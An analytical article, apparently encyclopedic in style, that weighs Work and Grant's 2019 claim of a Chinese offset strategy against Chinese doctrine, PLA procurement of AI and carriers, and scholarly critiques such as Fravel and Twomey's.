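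Later evidence has the same limits. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives cited procurement records in which the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a news agency story on ChinaTechNews, adds that the PLA has used such models in cyber training and explored AI agents on isolated internal networks. The PLA can run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on these networks because they don't need a connection to a company's servers. The committees' chairmen were arguing for wider restrictions on Chinese AI, and the story does not describe how well any of these systems performed.

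The PLA also depends partly on American technology. Probasco and colleagues found requests for advanced chips designed by the American companies NVIDIA and AMD. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, Reuters, 2026) reported that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to help train AI for defense. Learning from American models can help China keep up, but is unlikely to put it 20 years ahead.

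According to DefenseScoop (2025), the Pentagon's 2025 report found that in 2024 China kept investing in AI for uncrewed systems, intelligence, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns. Erickson (2025), in *U.S. Department of Defense/War Annual Reports to Congress on China's Military Power*, notes that much of the report's data stops in late 2024 or early 2025, and that most of what it says about Chinese technology was already public. There is plenty of evidence that China wants military AI and is spending on it, but no public evidence that AI has made the PLA superior to American forces.

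### Work's answer and Hasik's objection

Work still wanted to put AI throughout the American battle network, as he had proposed in the Third Offset. He told Strategic Studies Quarterly that it should be narrow AI, his term for software that carries out a limited task. He wanted to replace AWACS, the large radar aircraft that directs air battles, with a mix of crewed and uncrewed systems that used a great deal of narrow AI, and to do the same with JSTARS. He also wanted troops at the front to have better "cognitive" electronic warfare, which uses AI to deal with enemy signals.

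He did not think the Pentagon could do this alone. "We have to compete as a nation," he said, because AI would determine economic as well as military competitiveness. He did not say which agencies or companies should do what, or how much it would cost. In their March 2026 essay, the CSET researchers gave an example of how such an effort can go wrong. They complained that the government had declared Anthropic, a leading AI company, a supply chain risk and effectively barred it from government work, when the Pentagon needed closer ties with such companies.

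In a 2018 critique of the Third Offset, James Hasik doubted that AI and autonomy would give the United States a lasting advantage, and he saw no obvious reason why they should offset an opponent's strengths. If they did work, the armed forces would have to change their organization and doctrine profoundly. He suggested that the United States might find cheaper and more certain ways to deal with an enemy's local superiority.

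China's competitive language models support his doubt about a lasting lead. Work can't easily disagree, because he judged that China had reached broad parity by 2018. He could still answer that the United States needs AI to avoid falling behind, whether or not it can stay ahead. That is a good reason to invest, though a more modest one than achieving a new offset.

Hasik's objection applies equally to China. If neither country can keep a lead in AI for long, moving first will not give China the 20 years of superiority that Work says it hopes for. Bresnick and his co-authors likewise expect advantages to be "hard won but ultimately short-lived", and think the competition will depend on which side can put new systems into wide use faster.

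### Offset-X

The idea of an AI-based offset continued after Work left government. In 2022 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that studies technology and American competitiveness, proposed a strategy called Offset-X. Its founder, Ylli Bajraktari, had held several leadership roles under Work at the Pentagon, according to Manea's *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (2025). Work promoted the strategy that year with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. 19FortyFive's *Offset-X* (2022) quotes their description of it as "a technology-centered strategic approach" that would extend America's advantages and make up for its rivals' recent gains.

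SCSP wanted Offset-X to be the framework for the next National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defense policy. SCSP's defense panel developed the proposal further in *Offset-X* (2023).

SCSP revised the strategy again in *Offset-X Evolved* (2025), after visits to the Ukrainian front, meetings with Taiwanese officials, and tabletop exercises with technologists and military planners. More than 100 officials and experts contributed, and they shared the view that the future of warfare was no longer five or ten years away but had already arrived in Ukraine. Work had called the Third Offset a hypothesis, but by 2025 his successors could watch armies test parts of it every day.

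### Work's views on the risks of AI

Work thought much of the worry about military AI came from confusing narrow AI with general AI. Narrow AI, as he defined it, can devise several ways to carry out a task a person has assigned and choose among them. His example was a self-parking car, which compares a thousand ways into the space but cannot decide to drive somewhere else. General AI could set and change its own goals. Work said the Pentagon neither wanted nor was pursuing weapons with general AI, because no commander would want a weapon that might change its target. Instead, a person would choose the target and the weapon would choose how to attack it.

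He also said the Pentagon would always seek to keep a human "in the loop" for lethal decisions. The official requirement, as Bresnick and his co-authors quote it, is looser. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is open to interpretation.

The distinction has become harder to apply since 2018. Most people now use "general AI" for systems with a broad range of abilities, whoever sets their goals. An AI agent built on a language model can take a goal from a person and work out many intermediate goals itself, in almost any field. It is much less confined than the parking software, but it does not choose its own purpose. Work's assurance about narrow AI does not settle how much freedom a commander should give such an agent.

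Work did take one danger seriously even with limited systems. If armed forces relied too heavily on machines to warn of an attack, he said, a machine's mistake might undermine deterrence. He compared this to earlier times, when people had to interpret conflicting information and could also get it wrong, and admitted that "we do not have all the answers yet".

China's interest in forecasting software makes his concern more concrete. Some systems the PLA has requested would interpret world events from public sources, which an opponent could flood with false information. Bresnick and his co-authors warn that an attempt to deceive such a system could cause unintended escalation. In a nuclear crisis there would be little time to catch the mistake. According to Erickson, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile launch within about 90 seconds and get a warning to a command center in three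 or four minutes. He does not say that AI plays any part in this.

Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications paid little attention to escalation or to AI acting outside human control, although PLA authors do warn that American AI weapons could start an arms race. The researchers could not tell whether the PLA was unconcerned, discussed these dangers only in classified journals, or left them to civilian experts.

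Work doubted that international rules would help. He agreed that some basic norms might be desirable, especially for general AI, but could not see how anyone would enforce them when countries can hide what their systems do until they use them. Probasco and colleagues also think a binding agreement between Washington and Beijing is unlikely. They still recommend talks, which could set minimum technical standards for AI that advises commanders and build shared expectations about how to use it.

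## How the report was received and whether China has such a strategy

American newspapers covered the report on the day it came out, 6 June 2019, and led with its warning. Sonne (2019) wrote in The Washington Post's *U.S. military risks falling victim to China’s effort to gain technology edge* that American forces might be close to falling victim to a Chinese strategy. The South China Morning Post ran a version of the same story as *‘The Chinese are coming’*. Its headline overstated Work's former rank by calling him "former Pentagon chief", and the text described him as one of a growing number of serving and former officials giving such warnings.

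The Washington Times (2019) made the claim sound firmer than it was. It quoted a sentence from the CNAS report but replaced Work and Grant's caveat about considering "the possibility" with an ellipsis, so its readers saw a flat statement that the United States was close to becoming the victim of an offset strategy.

Robert Farley gave a calmer assessment in *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?*, published in The Diplomat in July. He thought the arguments would be familiar to most people who had followed the Chinese military over the previous decade. American analysts had already identified most of the themes, and the government had built them into policy. He still valued the report as an account of how one of the main architects of American technology strategy thought about China, and he called its history of Chinese weapons buying since the 1990s excellent.

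The Pentagon's later assessments describe some of the same Chinese aims, but that does not show that Work and Grant influenced them. The themes were circulating before 2019, as Farley said, and the Pentagon had been publishing reports on China's military since 2000.

### One strategy or several aims

Farley did not question that China had spent decades closing the gap with the United States. Work and Grant also make the stronger claim that a "disciplined and coherent military-technical offset strategy" guided what the PLA bought.

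China's leaders do plan their forces over decades and in stages, which seems to support Work and Grant's description of patient planning. Fravel (2019), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes three steps that Jiang Zemin set in 1997. The PLA would lay a foundation for modernization by 2010, complete mechanization and make great progress with information technology by 2020, and finish modernizing by the middle of the century. In 2017 Xi added an interim goal for 2035 and said the final result should be a "world-class military". However, Jiang's steps are targets for the PLA's own progress, and none of them calls for superiority over the United States.

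A more recent Chinese phrase, "strategic counterbalance", comes closer. According to Erickson, the Pentagon's 2025 report lists it as one of three "strategic capabilities" that the PLA wants by 2027. It means building up nuclear weapons and other strategic deterrents to offset American advantages. That is an offset in the ordinary sense, but it relies mainly on nuclear weapons, which are not among Work and Grant's five lines of effort.

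The case against a single strategy draws on an earlier dispute over the label "counter-intervention." In its 2012 report on China's military, the Pentagon presented this as China's own name for a strategy of keeping American forces out of a regional war. Fravel and Twomey (2015), in *Projecting Strategy*, looked for the term in Chinese sources. It was missing from China's defense white papers, the PLA's 2011 glossary of military terms and a prominent 2013 textbook on strategy. A survey of a dozen other books on doctrine and strategy found almost no mention of it. Chinese writers who did use it were often describing what Americans believed about China. The Pentagon dropped the attribution from its 2014 report. Twomey had once used the label himself, in a narrower discussion of Taiwan.

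The same Chinese books described a military with several jobs. The 2013 textbook listed four kinds of war China might face: a large defensive war on the mainland, a war over Taiwan, smaller wars over disputed territory, and low-intensity operations such as counterterrorism. Fighting the United States mattered most in a war over Taiwan, and even there it was one task among many. A 2012 textbook discussed responses to intervention by a powerful enemy, including attacks on its overseas bases. But Fravel and Twomey noted that in such passages the enemy has already joined the war, whereas American analysts usually describe a Chinese plan to keep the United States out.

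Part of this criticism does not apply to Work and Grant, who say openly that the label is their own. The rest applies because they write that China's strategy focused on making the losses from intervention so heavy that Washington would rule it out. That is very close to the aim that Fravel and Twomey think outsiders projected onto China.

Fravel and Twomey considered it highly unlikely that the PLA hides its real strategy. Some classified Chinese books that had reached foreign libraries did not use the term either, and PLA authors wrote openly about other sensitive subjects. A large military also has to train, organize and buy weapons to suit its strategy, so many of its members need to know the outline. This last point partly supports Work and Grant, because some of what they describe does appear in Chinese doctrine, above all system destruction warfare. But they have not produced a Chinese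 text that joins the five lines of effort into one plan to cancel America's technological lead.

Xi's aim of a world-class military does not fill that gap. Fravel testified about it two weeks after the CNAS report came out. He found no official definition, so he relied on commentaries by PLA officers and scholars. These writers treat "world-class" as a standard for building forces, and many say the PLA still falls short of it. The phrase does not specify whom those forces would fight or how, and Xi has also used it for universities and manufacturing. Fravel did think a world-class PLA would be able to match and deter the United States, which fits Work and Grant's second phase, parity, but not their third, superiority.

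Fravel looked for China's actual strategy in the military strategic guidelines, which the Communist Party's Central Military Commission issues with the top leader's consent. They identify whom China expects to fight, where, how and in what kind of war. The PLA had adopted nine sets since 1949, most recently in 2014. The 2014 guidelines still concentrated on limited wars near China, with Taiwan as the main target and the United States as an opponent to the extent that it helped defend the island. Fravel concluded that China wanted to stop the United States from playing a decisive role in its sovereignty disputes. Unlike Work and Grant's third phase, the strategy he described did not depend on driving American forces out of the region.

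No known document settles the question, so Work and Grant rely on what China bought. Purchases are good evidence of whom a country is preparing to fight, since a weapon like a ballistic missile that can hit a moving aircraft carrier has few likely targets outside the US Navy. They are much weaker evidence of a single plan. The same destroyer could fight Japan, India or the United States, and each branch of the PLA may have just bought what it wanted. Anyone looking back over twenty years can also pick out the weapons that fit a theory and ignore the rest.

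Fravel and Twomey mention some naval choices that fit the offset theory badly. In 2009 China stopped building the Houbei, a small missile boat suited to coastal waters, earlier than many observers had expected. It turned to corvettes about seven times as heavy and to 7,500-ton destroyers that can defend a fleet against aircraft. To test the theory fairly, one would have to count these ships along with the missiles and see whether it explains all of them better than a simpler account, in which China modernized its forces against several possible enemies.

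The best evidence would be the speeches in which Chinese leaders introduced each set of guidelines, and the five-year plans that turned the guidelines into programs. If the plans from the 1990s ranked projects by the American advantage each would cancel, Work and Grant would be right. If they mostly listed what each service needed for each possible war, Fravel and Twomey's description would be more accurate. Outsiders may not find out for a long time, since few people even within the PLA have access to the full text of the guidelines.

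### Copying and offsetting

The larger ships also bear on Farley's main question, whether China is trying to replicate American capabilities or offset them. A country that only wanted to offset America's carriers and stealth aircraft would spend its money on finding and destroying them. China has done that, but it has also built its own carriers and stealth aircraft. Farley pointed out that Work and Grant do not discuss those decisions, which suggested to him that China might have priorities other than offsetting the United States.

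Events since 2019 have strengthened his point. When Fravel and Twomey wrote, China had one aircraft carrier, the *Liaoning*. It now has three and, according to the Pentagon's 2025 report, wants six more by 2035. In *Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”*, Wood (2016) described the PLA's air force as still dominated by older aircraft. The J-20 stealth fighter had only recently entered low-rate production then, but the PLA now has it in large numbers.

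The fighter is the easier of the two to reconcile with the offset theory. China would need modern aircraft to contest the air over Taiwan, and Work and Grant expect it to match American equipment in the second phase.

Carriers are harder to explain. Fravel and Twomey argue that a force meant to fight near the Chinese coast would not need them, because aircraft and air-defense missiles on the mainland could protect its ships. Farther out, a Chinese fleet could threaten Japan, India or smaller countries around the South China Sea, but would be "acutely vulnerable to the United States". Carriers therefore seem to fit poorly with a strategy of offsetting American power, since they are expensive and the United States is especially good at sinking such ships.

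Carriers make more sense if China also wants to protect its interests overseas. Its navy once concentrated on the waters of East Asia, but Fravel describes its task gradually expanding to include the "far seas". In 2017, China opened a base in Djibouti, in East Africa. According to Erickson, the Pentagon believes China is considering further logistics sites in some combination of 21 countries. Fravel expects such bases to be useful in peacetime but quite vulnerable in a war with the United States.

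However, China is still trying to offset U.S. military advantages. The Pentagon now lists as operational an anti-ship version of the DF-27, a ballistic missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers. It judges that Chinese strikes would probably be effective up to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland, although the PLA may struggle to coordinate its services quickly enough.

Work and Grant could reply that a country can do both, which is consistent with the phases they describe. In 2016, Wood saw China still acquiring what he called "second offset" technologies, such as stealth aircraft and its own satellite navigation system, while also developing anti-ship missiles and other weapons meant to undercut American strengths. Farley agreed that China could do both for a while, but he thought it sometimes had to choose, though rising budgets have made such choices easier.

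The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove. If missiles count as offsetting and carriers count as the pursuit of parity, almost anything China buys will fit the theory. The phases also imply an order that China did not follow closely. It began work on the J-20 around the end of the 1990s, when, by Work and Grant's account, it was still looking for ways to win with inferior equipment.

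How China trains with its carriers would help show why it bought them. If they regularly practice fighting an American fleet east of Taiwan, supported by missiles on the mainland, they may well be part of a plan to push the United States back. If they spend most of their time demonstrating China's presence in the Indian Ocean and pressuring weaker neighbors, China probably bought them for other reasons. A breakdown of Chinese spending by program would also help by showing how much missile production China gave up to pay for the ships.

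### Who is reacting to whom

Work designed the Third Offset to counter China's military gains, but many Chinese writers saw it as a new American challenge that China would have to meet.

Some Chinese analysts were unimpressed at first. Wood cites Wang Peng and Shao Dan, professors at Chinese air force colleges, who wrote in November 2014 that the Third Offset Strategy would need a lot of money and political support. They also thought the United States would struggle to keep an edge because technology spreads easily. Ye Jianjun, a professor at a PLA academy, dismissed the plan as "Cold War thinking". Fan reports in *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* that Chinese analysts disagreed widely about its purpose. Some suspected it was a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race, or a hoax to hide American weakness. Others accepted it as a real attempt to regain technological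 superiority.

The best evidence that American policy spurred China concerns AI. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese academic articles from 1988 to 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Military officers, defense engineers, policy analysts and academics wrote most of them. The first article, from 1988, described American decision-support software and urged China to feel "some sense of urgency". Interest then stayed very low until 2015. It rose quickly after the Pentagon announced the Third Offset in late 2014 and Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in early 2016.

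Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and its name appears more often than the names of all other countries combined. Several authors treat American plans as a reason to hurry. Wang Li, who worked for a Chinese state electronics company, wrote in 2017 that the United States had released the Third Offset to widen its lead and that China "urgently needs to catch up". Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University thought that a country behind in mechanization could catch up by buying new equipment, and that one behind in information technology could catch up with time. But he feared that with AI, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up".

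American policy may also have shaped the national AI plan that Work cites as evidence of China's ambition. The White House published two AI strategy documents in 2016, and many Chinese strategists took them as a sign that Washington was making AI a national priority. China issued its own plan in July 2017. *The US Factor* treats the plan as emulating the American approach, and outside analysts have found considerable similarities between its objectives and detailed recommendations and those in the American documents.

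This complicates Work and Grant's account of China's motives. The articles are mostly about catching up, and they express considerable admiration for American AI. Writers who fear falling behind can still hope to lead one day, as the 2030 goal suggests, but the right American response depends on which motive is stronger. If it was fear, a heavily publicized American effort could make China work harder. Work believed in revealing some capabilities to deter an adversary, but he did not discuss whether this might lead the adversary to speed up.

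The Third Offset's influence is easy to overstate. AlphaGo shocked the Chinese public as well as the military, and AI was advancing rapidly around the world, so Chinese interest would probably have grown anyway. *The US Factor* acknowledges that China had AI initiatives before 2016. Its sample consists of open academic articles, which do not represent the PLA's official position. A search of titles may also exaggerate the change, because authors may have started using a fashionable word for work they were already doing. Few of the articles urged caution, but Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that adopting AI too hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

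The Third Offset also came too late to explain most of what Work and Grant describe. By 2014, China had been building its missile force and studying attacks on battle networks for well over a decade. Those efforts were largely a reaction to earlier American actions, as Work and Grant say, starting with the Gulf War and the 1996 crisis. Fravel and Twomey go back further, to the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1958, when China could not stop American ships from sailing within three nautical miles of its shores.

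Fravel and Twomey describe a security dilemma, in which each country arms to protect itself and makes the other feel less safe. China regards unification with Taiwan as a defensive goal and wants weapons to deal with American intervention. The United States sees those weapons as a threat to its position in Asia and develops ways to defeat them. Either government can make the other appear to have started the cycle by choosing a convenient starting date. They worry that exaggerating how much China's strategy targets the United States makes the cycle worse. Work and Grant could fairly answer that underestimating a real threat is also dangerous.

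Records from a fairly short period could show how much the Third Offset influenced China's military work on AI. The PLA issued its development outline for 2016 to 2020 in May 2016, eighteen months after the Pentagon announced the strategy and only a few months after AlphaGo's victory. If AI already had a large place in Chinese military plans and budgets before November 2014, the Third Offset at most sped up that work. If the officials who drafted the outline added AI after that date and cited the American strategy as a reason, Work's effort to regain a lead helped create the competition he was warning about in 2019.
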